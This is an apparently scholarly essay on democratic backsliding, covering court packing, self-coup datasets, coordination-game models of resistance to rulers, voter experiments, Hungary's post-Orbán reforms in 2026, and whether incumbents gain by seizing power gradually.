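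In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), Landau argues that leaders who want to stay in power amend or replace the constitution so that they become hard to dislodge and the courts can no longer check them. In *Healing Liberal Democracies*, Dixon and Landau define abuse more precisely, as a change that undermines the "minimum core" of democracy, meaning free and fair multiparty elections, political rights and freedoms, and basic checks and balances.

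Landau's account fits Hungary, Venezuela and El Salvador, where governments rewrote their constitutions. It fits Poland less well, because Law and Justice could change only ordinary laws. His later work with Dixon on courts covers such cases. Judges in several countries claim the power to annul a constitutional amendment that violates the constitution's basic principles. Landau thought in 2013 that would-be autocrats could easily avoid this standard defence, and the work with Dixon makes it look weaker still. The Nicaraguan judges used the power to remove a term limit, and the Venezuelan judges used it to protect Maduro's full term.

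Critics have mostly attacked Landau's remedies. *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective*, a post on a constitutional law blog, accepts his diagnosis but calls his solutions "needlessly conservative" because they would largely eliminate constituent assemblies and popular participation in writing constitutions. The objection has some force in countries such as Venezuela, where almost everyone had lost confidence in the old institutions and they needed replacing.

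### Telling reform from capture

None of these governments admitted to capturing a court. Hungary's government said that a uniform retirement age was fairer and made room for younger judges. It could justify the extra seats on the Constitutional Court by the added work of hearing individuals' complaints about rights violations. Turkey had also combined extra seats with individual complaints, and Scheppele admits that critics could not tell whether the courts were being strengthened or compromised. Poland's governing party said it was clearing out "postcommunists". Bukele told foreign critics of the 2021 dismissals that his side was cleaning house and that it was none of their business.

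Chávez's supporters had a stronger case than most for changing the court. The opposition had backed a coup, and Human Rights Watch concedes that some judges may have let their politics influence their rulings. Supporters also said that twelve more judges would relieve an overworked court. But the judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed agreed that only two or three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. The electoral chamber heard the fewest cases, yet it got two new judges like the others, enough to reverse its majority on the referendum. Iris Varela, a pro-government legislator, left little doubt about the political motive when she said that the law would get the "coup-backing" judges off the court.

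Few legislators are so frank, and observers usually have to infer a law's purpose from its details. They can ask whether the change removes people already in office, who picks their successors, and whether the stated problem has a simpler solution. Hungary's retirement rule is suspect on all three counts. The government could have lowered the age gradually, and it did so after the European ruling. These questions are less useful for a law that only creates new seats.

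Scheppele would also look at what else the government is doing, and suspects any leader who launches a sustained attack on the institutions that check him. This wider pattern is a better guide than any single law, but it takes time to emerge, so an observer who decides early may be wrong. In 2023 Israel's government proposed to give the governing coalition control over the appointment of judges and to limit the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws. The government said that unelected judges had taken too much power from elected politicians. *Judicial Reform or Abusive Constitutionalism in Israel* (2023) calls the changes "abusive" or "proto-abusive". The second term fits a plan whose effects nobody had yet seen.

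Venezuela shows that the severity of a measure can be misleading. In 1999 an emergency commission removed hundreds of judges in a few months, a more drastic step than anything in the 2004 law. Politicians of all parties supported it because the courts were notoriously corrupt, and only 0.8 percent of Venezuelans had said in a survey the year before that they trusted them. The new Supreme Court had 20 judges, chosen almost unanimously and protected by a two-thirds rule. The 2004 law removed three of them and added twelve seats, and a simple majority chose all fifteen new judges.

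## How often do the two routes succeed, and can they be reversed?

Orbán, Chávez and Bukele all ended up with friendly courts, but estimating how often incumbents succeed also requires counting those who failed. Each research team has counted something slightly different.

### Counting attempts

A Washington Post story by David Nakamura, published the day before the attack on the Capitol, is the source of a much-repeated count of 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and the start of 2021, with 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Goldsmith counts 147, but his period runs from 1950 to 2022, so the near match may be a coincidence. He combined eight existing datasets with new research and excluded another 90 incidents that did not fully meet his criteria. He says scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

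John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times within days of Yoon's martial law that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. Bermeo found that executive coups had almost disappeared from democracies by 2013, but much of the increase came after her data end, and Chin and Wright use a wider category. Only about one in five of the leaders they count suspended or annulled the constitution, while around 40 percent tried to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Their list includes Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 result but excludes Evo Morales's escape from Bolivia's term limits in 2017, because the courts approved it.

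For slower methods, the largest collection is Baturo and Tolstrup's, which has 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Their definition excludes attempts that achieved nothing, so the collection can't be used to calculate a success rate. Zhu started with 279 of their cases, apparently one per leader, dropped the 229 in which the leader gained power but no extra time in office, and added 33 from other sources, for a total of 83.

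Williamson, Akor and Edgell, in *Democracy in Trouble*, come closest to counting executive aggrandizement itself. They use an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1, which the V-Dem Institute in Sweden builds mainly from experts' ratings. An episode of decline starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. They found 92 such episodes that began in democracies after 1900, of which 17 were still running at the end of 2022. Democracy survived only ten of the other 75. They then removed the 40 episodes shorter than three years, many of which began with a coup or the closure of a legislature, leaving 35.

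| Source | What it counts | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | Illegal power grabs by democratically elected leaders, 1945 to 2024 | 46 | More than 80 percent succeeded |
| Zhu | Leaders in any regime extending their time in office, 1945 to 2023 | 83 | 77 percent succeeded |
| Williamson and colleagues | Aggrandizement in democracies lasting three years or more, 1900 to 2022 | 35 | 80 percent ended in the breakdown of democracy |

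Ordinary coups succeed only about half the time, so incumbents do much better than outsiders. The three rates are too close to suggest that the gradual route succeeds more often than the sudden one. Zhu attributes the high rate partly to slow, legal-looking methods, which give a leader time to win over elites and make resistance harder to organise. But the leaders Chin and Wright studied broke the law and succeeded at least as often.

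Zhu's breakdown by method also counts against this explanation. Zhu counts all 25 cases in which leaders abolished term limits, declared themselves president for life, or delayed or cancelled elections as successes, although the thesis elsewhere calls Sukarno's attempt to become Indonesia's president for life a failure. Leaders who changed the rules so that they could run again succeeded in 26 of 37 cases. Zhu concludes that a leader's control of the army, courts and legislature matters more than how legal the method is. A leader probably tries the most blatant methods only when nobody is left to stop him.

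The two routes may differ more in the consequences of failure than in the rate of success. Chin and Wright found only one leader who failed at a self-coup and then kept office for more than a year, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic. He stayed to the end of his term, but after the flawed election of 1994 he had to accept a new one in 1996 without standing in it. Leaders who fail by legal means are usually safer. When Argentina's Supreme Court refused Carlos Menem another term in 1999, he gave up the attempt, and nobody removed him for trying.

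### Why the rates are hard to compare

Researchers can hardly miss an incumbent who sends soldiers to the legislature and fails, but one who takes two or three small steps, meets resistance and stops may not appear in any dataset. Orbán's first government, from 1998 to 2002, centralised authority in the executive and reduced parliament's oversight. Hungary's score changed too little to count as an episode. Orbán lost the next election, so if this was an early attempt at aggrandizement, it was a failure that the data leave out. Lowering the threshold would catch more such cases, but Williamson and colleagues found that it would also bring in more changes too small to distinguish from error in the experts' ratings.

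The start date of a gradual case is also a judgement. In the V-Dem data, Hungary's decline begins in 2006, when a Socialist, Ferenc Gyurcsány, was prime minister. A leaked recording showed that he had lied about the economy to win re-election, and Fidesz encouraged violent protests against him. A researcher interested in Orbán would date the start to 2010, when he took office, which would cut the time to breakdown from twelve years to eight. Zhu avoids the problem by dating each case from a pivotal event, such as the vote on a constitutional amendment. That gives a precise date but leaves out the preparation.

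Unfinished cases also bias the survival rate, which would rise from 13 percent to 29 percent if democracy survived all 17 episodes still running in 2022. Chin and Wright point out that a president presumably attempts a self-coup only when he expects it to work, so the 80 percent success rate is weak evidence about the chances of a president who has so far held back.

Finally, the studies define success differently. Zhu counts Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil as a success because he won the right to a second term, though he served it and left. In *Democracy in Trouble*, the measure is whether democracy broke down, whoever was in charge. Sirimavo Bandaranaike began Sri Lanka's democratic decline in 1970, but lost the 1977 election so badly that her party kept only eight of 168 seats. Her opponent, J. R. Jayewardene, completed the decline, so the case counts as a breakdown even though Bandaranaike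 herself failed to keep power.

### What the incumbents who failed did differently

To find out why some democracies survive, Williamson and colleagues compared each of five survivors with the case of democratic breakdown closest to it in starting year and starting score. For example, they paired South Korea, which began at 0.846, with Hungary, which began at 0.853. They left out two other survivors, Lesotho and Moldova, because they judged that something other than aggrandizement had caused the decline there.

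| Democracy survived | Matched breakdown | How the incumbent lost control |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–1975 | Sri Lanka, 1970–1983 | Indira Gandhi called an election she expected to win |
| Bulgaria, 2001–2018 | India, 2000–2017 | Boyko Borisov lost office after corruption scandals |
| Ecuador, 2007–2013 | Turkey, 2005–2013 | Rafael Correa agreed not to run again, and his successor turned on him |
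| South Korea, 2008–2014 | Hungary, 2006–2018 | Legislators impeached Park Geun-hye over corruption |
| Slovenia, 2011–2021 | Hungary, 2006–2018 | Janez Janša lost an election after scandals and a poor response to Covid |

Incumbents used much the same methods whether or not democracy survived. They went after the media, civic groups and usually the courts, and put loyalists in charge of them. According to Williamson and colleagues, the democracies that survived differed in that their incumbents made serious mistakes. Corruption or economic mismanagement set off protests, and the leaders then overestimated their popularity and underestimated the institutions that could still stop them.

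In India, Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, after a court convicted her of corruption in her election campaign. For 21 months she ruled by decree, jailed opponents and censored the press, and the government postponed elections twice. By January 1977 inflation had fallen and the opposition was divided, so she called an election for March, released thousands of prisoners and relaxed the censorship. She lost her own seat. In Sri Lanka, President Jayewardene was more careful. He had promised to dissolve parliament if he won the 1982 presidential election. He won, but the results suggested that his party would lose its two-thirds majority, so he called a referendum on extending parliament's life by six years instead.

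However, it is easy to call a decision a mistake once its outcome is known. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used lethal force against the Gezi Park protesters in Istanbul in 2013. If he had fallen from power, the crackdown would surely be counted as a mistake. Correa compromised with his protesters and lost control of his succession. In South Korea, the decline ended in 2014, two years before the scandal that brought Park down broke. Her removal therefore cannot explain why the decline stopped, though it may explain why democracy recovered.

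The number of seats each leader's party held in parliament explains several of the pairs at least as well. The ruling parties in Sri Lanka, Turkey and Hungary won majorities large enough to rewrite the rules. Lee Myung-bak and Park had only slim majorities, and Janša's party had no majority. Gandhi is the main exception, since she controlled parliament and changed the constitution many times but still lost. Williamson and colleagues also think nationalist appeals helped incumbents survive a crisis, because leaders could blame minorities or migrants. They call all these conclusions tentative because they had only nine cases.

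### Can a later government undo it?

Bermeo argues that today's forms of backsliding are easier to reverse than older ones. This is plausible because elections continue, so voters can still remove the incumbent. But the successor would then have to restore the checks on executive power, which may be much harder.

Zhu's results suggest the opposite. A country's score on Polity V, another measure of democracy, falls sharply after an ordinary coup but usually returns to its old level within two years, whereas after an autocoup it falls and stays down. Two years is a short time, though, and most of these autocoups took place in countries that were not democracies beforehand. Failed self-coups are the easiest to reverse. Once the cabinet had lifted Yoon's decree, South Korea had no packed court or rewritten electoral law to undo.

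Hungary is a better test, because Orbán had sixteen years to entrench his party. On 12 April 2026 the opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz won 52, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*. Fidesz's own electoral rules probably helped Tisza this time. Tisza won eight seats more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution, so Magyar could remove officials whom an ordinary majority could not have removed.

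*Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria* (Stan, 2026) reports that he began with the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom he called Orbán's "puppet". On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment that ended Sulyok's term the day after it took effect, and Sulyok left. *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (n-tv, 2026) reports that the amendment also set age limits for constitutional judges. The government abolished 16 foundations and says that this returned assets worth 1.28 trillion forints to direct state control. It also set up an office to recover public money. In August Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which can start work there only after a Hungarian prosecutor is appointed, probably in 2027.

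Other parts of Orbán's system remained in place at the end of 2026. Magyar announced on 2 December that work on a new constitution was beginning, and he has promised a new constitution and electoral law by 2030, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The Constitutional Court has also ruled against him. Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar* reports that it found parts of his law on state-linked assets unconstitutional, partly because they unjustifiably restricted minority investors' rights. Magyar blamed lobbying by oligarchs and promised to settle the matter within days. The judges may have been protecting Orbán's network, but investors' rights are also an ordinary ground for striking down a law.

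The methods look like those of Orbán, who also changed judges' retirement age and amended the constitution without his opponents' votes. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), in Magyar Nemzet, a daily close to Fidesz, complains of laws written for particular people. A new eight-year limit on prime ministers counts terms served since 1990 and so bars only Orbán. Another rule, which applies from the 2030 election, limits members of parliament to 12 years. By the paper's count, it affects half the members of Fidesz, its ally and the far-right Mi Hazánk, and nobody in Tisza. The paper's complaint is partisan, but ČT24 also reports doubts about whether the government is overstepping the rule of law in trying to restore it. In May, Sulyok asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, for an opinion, but he was out of office months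 before it was due.

Magyar had a strong reason to act this way, since Fidesz's long-term appointees could have blocked him and the only quick way to remove them was to amend the constitution. A successor without two thirds of the seats would have had to wait for their terms to end. In Poland, an ordinary majority can repeal Law and Justice's laws, but the party's judges on the Constitutional Tribunal could still strike down the repeal.

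Defeated leaders also come back. Orbán lost in 2002 and 2006 before he won in 2010, and Janša returned to office after eight years. Williamson and colleagues found that in Slovenia, Bulgaria and India, the governments in between stopped the attacks on democracy but did not repair enough of the damage to end the decline, and the returning parties resumed where they had left off. The eight-year limit prevents Orbán from becoming prime minister again, but another Fidesz leader could win and, with two thirds of the seats, repeal the limit.

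## Are small breaches harder to resist than an open one?

Past attempts give little sign that the gradual route succeeds more often than the sudden one. There is still a well-developed theory of why it might, based on the choices of people who could resist. A police chief who refuses an order or a legislator who climbs a fence takes a personal risk, and their resistance works only if enough others join them. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

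### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a problem of this kind. In its game, a ruler faces two groups of citizens. He can respect the rights of both, exploit both, or exploit one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to challenge him. A group that challenges him loses something whether or not the challenge works, and it works only if both groups join.

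*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turned the game into a laboratory experiment, and its payoffs show why sharing the gains works. A violation takes 6 units from the victim and destroys half of them, so the ruler gains 3. If he exploits only one group, he gives 1 of those 3 units to the other. Suppose the ruler starts with 6 units and each group with 8, each group that challenges him loses 1, and he ends up with nothing if both groups challenge him.

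| What the ruler does | Who challenges | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | Nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits both | Nobody | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits both | Only A | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Exploits both | Both | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploits A and pays B | Nobody | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Exploits A and pays B | Only A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Exploits A and pays B | Both | 0 | 7 | 7 |

When the ruler exploits both groups, they want the same thing, and the only difficulty is whether each trusts the other to join a challenge. A group that challenges alone gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2. With these numbers, a group should challenge if it thinks the other has a better than one in six chance of joining.

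When the ruler exploits A and pays B, trust no longer helps. B gets 9 units by standing aside and 7 by joining A in resisting, so it stands aside. A expects this and does nothing either. The three players together get 19 units instead of 22, but the ruler gets 8 instead of 6. Something similar happened in France, where the monarchist majority took the vote from many poor men in 1850. The next year, the republicans refused to help that majority get its own troops.

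### Repetition and bright lines

Weingast's solution depends on the groups facing the same ruler repeatedly. In a ten-round game, if B joins A in the first round and the ruler exploits neither group afterwards, B gets 7 in the first round and 8 in each of the other nine, or 79 in all. Standing aside gets B 90 if it stays in favour throughout, but only 27 if the ruler exploits both groups for the other nine rounds. B should therefore help A if it thinks the chance of that exploitation is more than about 17 percent. It also has to believe that A will help, now and later.

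A bright line is a rule so clear that everyone can see when someone breaks it and knows that others see it too. Such a rule makes it easier for each of two groups, A and B, to believe that the other will help resist a ruler's breach. If they have agreed in advance what counts as a violation, A can be confident that B has recognised one, and B knows that if it stands aside, it will lose A's help in future. A ruler who expects both groups to respond will respect the limit out of self-interest, so Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

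Weingast's historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown rewrote town charters to drive the Whigs out of local government, which benefited the rival Tories. James II then used the same method against the Tories when they refused to repeal the laws that kept Catholics out of office. In 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what a king could not do, such as suspend laws or raise money without Parliament's consent. Both parties had accepted the list, so neither could easily deny later that a king who broke it had done wrong. Weingast (2005) returns to this case in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* and argues that constitutions often come out of crises.

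Cason and Mui are less hopeful about repetition, because the ruler remembers past rounds too. If B defends A, the ruler can make B the next victim and offer A the bribe. In their experiment, leaders went after favoured players who had challenged them. Repeating the game reduced exploitation, but leaders still chose to divide the players at least half the time.

Two changes made resistance more common. In one version, the experimenters reshuffled the labels A and B every round so that the leader could not tell who had defied him, and favoured players became significantly more likely to resist. In another, the two players could privately tell each other whether they intended to challenge. This reduced exploitation substantially, and the favoured player's message mattered most. Messages between strangers who met only once worked as well as repeated play without messages. Players were free to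 lie, but the leader could not block their messages. Real incumbents can block communication, which may be part of the reason Montesinos paid more for television than for judges.

### Focal points and the election calendar

Millions of citizens cannot message each other privately before each decision, but the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can sometimes coordinate without talking. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Noon is a better time to meet than eleven only because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling's idea became known as the focal point.

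A legal rule can be a focal point for resistance even if it is not very good. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), which Weingast wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, criticises social scientists who equate law with a government strong enough to enforce it. Law can also help ordinary people agree on when to act together to punish someone. The rule that let South Korea's National Assembly end martial law by majority vote worked this way.

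Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, uses the same reasoning to explain why a country would hold elections even if rulers behaved well only because they feared a revolt. Citizens judge a government on different information. A farmer after a good harvest and a worker who has just lost his job will disagree about whether the government has failed, so there is no moment at which everyone concludes that it is time to rebel. An election calendar provides that moment, because everybody knows when the vote is due and, if the ruler cancels or openly rigs it, knows that others have noticed. Voters also learn from the result how many other people are unhappy.

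The public's threat to rebel protects the election itself much better than the conditions around it. Sri Lanka's president, Jayewardene, replaced a parliamentary election with a referendum on postponing it, so his party could still base its claim to stay on a vote. Fearon recognises that "subtle or piecemeal electoral fraud" may weaken the threat to rebel. He shows that an opposition party or another organisation that can detect fraud, even imperfectly, and announce it can sometimes restore the threat. Under some conditions, the incumbent then prefers holding fair elections to ruling without them and facing occasional damaging revolts.

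Foreign observers can do this too. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* finds that post-election protests are more likely and last longer when international observers have criticised the vote. Worse elections presumably produce both harsher reports and angrier losers, so the reports may not cause all of the difference.

### Small steps in the same game

Under the payoffs above, a ruler is harder to resist when he takes less at a time. If he takes 2 units from each group instead of 6, and a challenge still costs 1, each group has to be more than 50 percent sure that the other will join before a challenge is worthwhile, up from about 17 percent. If he takes 1 unit or less, a challenge isn't worth its cost even when it is certain to succeed. He can take all 6 units in steps that small, and nobody who judges each step separately has a reason to challenge him.

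*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of formal models, makes the same assumption about the burden of opposing the incumbent. In its general model, a court or opposition party that opposes him bears a fixed burden and has a fixed probability of stopping him, however large his move. If it considers only the damage from that one move, it will oppose him when the damage multiplied by the probability of stopping him exceeds the burden.

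Resistance probably does not take the same effort and risk whatever the size of the breach. Suing over judges' retirement age demands much less of people than standing in front of soldiers. If effort and risk fall in proportion to the size of the step, splitting a breach into small steps no longer makes each one less worth resisting.

Ambiguity helps the ruler even when groups risk little by resisting. Suppose each group recognises a small step as a violation only half the time, independently of the other, so that both recognise it one time in four. A group that recognises it then has only an even chance that the other has too. That is not quite enough to justify a challenge when the ruler takes 2 units, but more than enough when he takes 6. Small steps are usually also the ambiguous ones, so the small loss and the ambiguity both discourage resistance.

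Most small steps also harm few people directly. Hungary's new retirement age removed 274 judges and prosecutors in its first year, and Peru's government took Channel 2 from one man. Everyone else is then in the position of group B without the bribe, and still does better by standing aside, getting 8 units instead of 7. The government doesn't have to bribe them, though it may have to keep them from thinking about who will be next.

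The legal form of a step matters most for officials. When Castillo told the police chief to enter Congress and detain the attorney general, the chief asked on what grounds and got no answer. A Hungarian clerk who refused to process a judge's retirement in 2012 would have been breaking the law, at least until the Constitutional Court struck down the retirement rule that July.

Haggard and Kaufman's theory of backsliding ends with the same mechanism. They argue that legally ambiguous steps, especially popular ones, disorient the public, which often cannot see what is happening until it is too late to respond. Governments add to the confusion by hiding their intentions and controlling information. The incumbent's new powers and the disorder among his opponents then reinforce each other. In the *Journal of Democracy*, they conclude from sixteen cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and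 the United States that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions".

These cases are good evidence that oppositions facing incremental abuse are often divided, but weaker evidence that the small steps divided them. Haggard and Kaufman left self-coups out of their study, so they cannot show how similar oppositions respond to an open breach. In their account, polarization splits a country before the incumbent does anything, and a polarized opposition might also fail to unite against an open breach. In Hungary, the left and Jobbik had many reasons to run separately in 2014 that were unrelated to the pace of Orbán's reforms.

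### Voters who see the breach and accept it

All of this assumes that people would stop the incumbent if they could act together. Some of them may prefer to let him continue. In a model by the political scientist Milan Svolik, which Grillo and colleagues describe, voters care about both fair elections and policy. Voters with extreme views will accept some manipulation to get the policies they want, and if there are enough of them, the incumbent's best strategy is to manipulate the election. More polarized electorates therefore get less fair elections.

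Svolik assumes that a voter's dislike of manipulation grows with the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single act of 0.9 lowers her goodwill toward the incumbent by 0.81, while three acts of 0.3, if she judges them separately, lower it by a total of 0.27. Modellers use squares partly because they make the algebra easier, and his model doesn't include a series of steps. But if people react much more strongly to large violations than to small ones, an incumbent can lose less support by taking the same power in steps.

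Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski do not even assume that voters dislike manipulation. In their model, as Grillo and colleagues summarise it, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. When the incumbent is fairly popular and his rivals are likely to be extremists, voters keep supporting him while he tilts elections a little further each time. Better information would not make them resist, because they already understand what he is doing and have decided that the chance to replace him isn't worth much.

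Matthew Graham and Svolik tested how much American voters would give up for democracy in an experiment published in 2020 as *Democracy in America?*. In 2018 they showed about 1,700 Americans pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature, describing each candidate's party, background and policy positions. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or thinking the governor should ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The researchers varied these details at random, so any difference in votes between otherwise similar candidates measured the effect of the undemocratic position.

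Respondents punished undemocratic candidates only lightly. Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by about 11.7 percent on average, and by only 3.5 percent in realistic contests, where a Democrat faced a Republican and the two had the usual policy differences. When punishing an undemocratic candidate meant voting against their own party, only about 13 percent of respondents did so. Supporters of the two parties behaved similarly.

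Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's special election for Congress in May 2017. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the news. Gianforte won the seat but lost support, mainly in politically moderate precincts. Voters in strongly Republican precincts mostly stayed with their party.

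An earlier experiment by Svolik in Venezuela also found that voters near the political centre punished undemocratic candidates more than voters at the extremes did. Suthan Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) offered a different explanation for such results, using experiments in the United States and 22 democracies around the world. People tended to judge a politician's undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served a policy they liked, and to call a politician undemocratic for pursuing a policy they disliked even if he broke no rule. On this account, many voters don't knowingly sacrifice democracy for policy, because they have persuaded themselves that the behaviour is democratic.

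The two explanations have different consequences for coordination. Voters who recognize a violation and accept it might change their minds if accepting it meant giving up more, but those who do not recognize it cannot join a protest against it, even if the violation would be clear to a lawyer.

The American experiment probably overstates how much voters punish undemocratic candidates in one way and understates it in another. Respondents read about the undemocratic position in one plain sentence, whereas real voters have to find out about it and then hear their own party deny it. But respondents choosing between two invented candidates have no reason to fear for the country, and they might take a real threat more seriously. Nearly all the positions were also minor breaches compared with closing a legislature. The results show that American voters mostly don't punish small violations by their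 own side, but leave open whether they would punish a large one.

### Reacting too strongly

Cleary and Öztürk argue in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* that resisting the first small step with everything available often makes matters worse, even if small steps are dangerous because people wait too long to respond. They compare Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela, and think studies of backsliding have focused too much on the incumbent and on cases where he won.

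When a president uses a decree to get around the legislature on one issue, the opposition has to guess whether he plans to sideline the legislature altogether. It may regret failing to resist a real threat, but overreacting to a harmless decree wastes its resources and may provoke him into taking more power. The president, in turn, doesn't know how committed his opponents are to democratic rules or how angry a given step will make them. Cleary and Öztürk think this uncertainty is why incumbents begin gradually.

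Matthew Cleary and Aykut Öztürk divide opposition responses to democratic backsliding into moderate ones, which try to block or reverse a particular measure, and radical ones, which try to remove the incumbent before his term ends. The classification depends more on the goal than the method. A court case against a decree is moderate, while a court case to ban the president's party is radical. A boycott over a specific law is moderate, but it becomes radical if its leaders want the president to resign. They find that radical responses worsened the breakdown of democracy in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, while moderate ones helped to preserve it in Ecuador and, for a long time, in Bolivia. Oppositions were especially likely to try irregular removal after losing elections.

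In Weingast's game, a ruler behaves only because he fears that his subjects will remove him, and that threat works only if both groups of subjects carry it out. A radical opposition that acts without the incumbent's supporters is like one group challenging alone, which harms itself and changes nothing. In practice, it can also strengthen the incumbent. The failed coup of April 2002 left Chávez in office, and his allies could then describe packing the Supreme Court as a defence against coup plotters.

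A comparison of five countries can't show how much radical opposition tactics contribute to democratic breakdown. Oppositions probably turn radical where the incumbent threatens them most and elections look hopeless, so radical tactics may partly be a symptom of a breakdown already under way. Cleary and Öztürk acknowledge that moderation is also risky, because minor attacks can add up until the opposition has given up democracy without a fight. They also find that the reasons to stay moderate weaken with time. Waiting for the next election makes sense while the incumbent can still lose it, but the steps an opposition lets pass may determine whether that remains possible.

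### Disputed lines and popular breaches

A clear rule is only useful while people agree on what it forbids. El Salvador's constitution seemed to bar immediate re-election in several places, until judges whom Bukele's party had just appointed read it differently. An incumbent who controls the highest court can change a rule's meaning through a legal procedure. His opponents then have to argue that the court is illegitimate, which is much harder for the public to check than a date or a count of votes. An ambitious leader can also see from a clear rule how far he may go. If Bermeo is right about foreign donors, their rule against coups helped to push such leaders towards methods that it did not cover.

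Even an undisputed breach may not unite people against it. Fujimori closed Congress in full view, and most Peruvians approved. Saied suspended parliament on television, and the first reaction many Tunisians saw from their neighbours was cheering. Both presidents gave the public the kind of common signal that Schelling and Fearon have in mind, but it helped the presidents by showing potential resisters how few they were.

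## When does an incumbent do better by moving slowly?

An incumbent who wants full power can take one large risk or many small ones. A small breach may be harder to resist than a large one because the people who could stop it struggle to coordinate, but every extra step gives them another chance to stop the incumbent.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a sudden attempt succeeds half the time, while the gradual route takes ten steps and opponents have a 5 percent chance of stopping each one. The incumbent has to get through all ten, so his chance of full power is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. If opponents have an 8 percent chance of stopping each step, his chance drops to about 43 percent.

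An incumbent who moves slowly also has more time to lose office for reasons unrelated to his latest step, such as a recession or a scandal. If this risk is 2 percent at each step, his chance of surviving a step falls from 95 to 93.1 percent, and his chance of completing all ten falls to about 49 percent.

| Route | Chance of full power |
|---|---|
| One sudden attempt | 50% |
| Ten steps, 5% chance of being stopped at each | 60% |
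| Ten steps, 8% at each | 43% |
| Ten steps, 5% at each, plus a 2% removal risk | 49% |
| Ten steps, 5% at each, plus a 10% removal risk | 21% |
| Five steps at 5%, then five at 2% after capturing a court | 70% |
| Five steps at 5%, then five at 10% against alerted opponents | 46% |

Splitting a seizure of power into steps gives no advantage in itself. Ten steps with a 6.7 percent risk each are as dangerous as one attempt with a 50 percent risk, so the gradual route is better only if a step a tenth of the size carries a risk below 6.7 percent.

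The result also depends on the assumed 50 percent chance that a sudden self-coup succeeds, which is roughly the success rate of ordinary coups. Chin and Wright found that more than 80 percent of self-coups by elected leaders succeeded. To do better than 80 percent, an incumbent taking ten steps would need a risk of failure below about 2.2 percent at each step. Estimates for the gradual route vary even more. Williamson and colleagues found that most of their long episodes of aggrandizement ended in the breakdown of democracy. But *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that backsliding between 1920 and 2019 was followed by democratic survival more often than by breakdown. The two presumably count different episodes as backsliding.

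### What failure costs

An incumbent usually loses more from a failed self-coup than from a failed gradual attempt. Suppose he values full power at 100, an ordinary presidency at 50 and prison at −100. A self-coup with even odds is then worth 0 to him on average, which is worse than remaining an ordinary president. If opponents who block a small step merely leave him in office, the gradual route is worth about 72 even with only a 43 percent chance of success. A self-coup is better for him than an ordinary presidency only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. That fits Chin and Wright's suggestion that presidents attempt self-coups only when they expect to succeed.

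The comparison changes when he is about to lose the presidency anyway. If he can retire safely, which is worth 0 to him, a self-coup is worth trying only if it is more likely than not to succeed. If he expects to go to prison once he leaves office, any chance of success is better than none. Incumbents who expect prison should therefore attempt self-coups at worse odds than others do, and fail more often.

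### Courts that approve one claim after another

The calculation fixes the risk of each step in advance. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) instead models a court that judges every step and can foresee the later ones. The executive's authority is a number from 0 to 1. In each period the executive claims some amount, and the court upholds or rejects the claim. An upheld claim becomes a permanent precedent, while a rejected one permanently freezes the executive's authority at its existing level. The court has a preferred level of authority, which rises in emergencies, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from that level.

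Suppose the court prefers 0.3 in calm times and the executive already has 0.3. A claim to full authority would cost the court 0.49 per period, but a claim to 0.31 would cost it only 0.0001. Rejecting the small claim would leave the executive stuck at 0.3 in every future emergency, and in one that called for 0.8 the court's loss would be 0.25. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an emergency outweighs the immediate cost of saying yes. (This leaves out the court's knowledge that further claims will follow, which Howell and colleagues include.)

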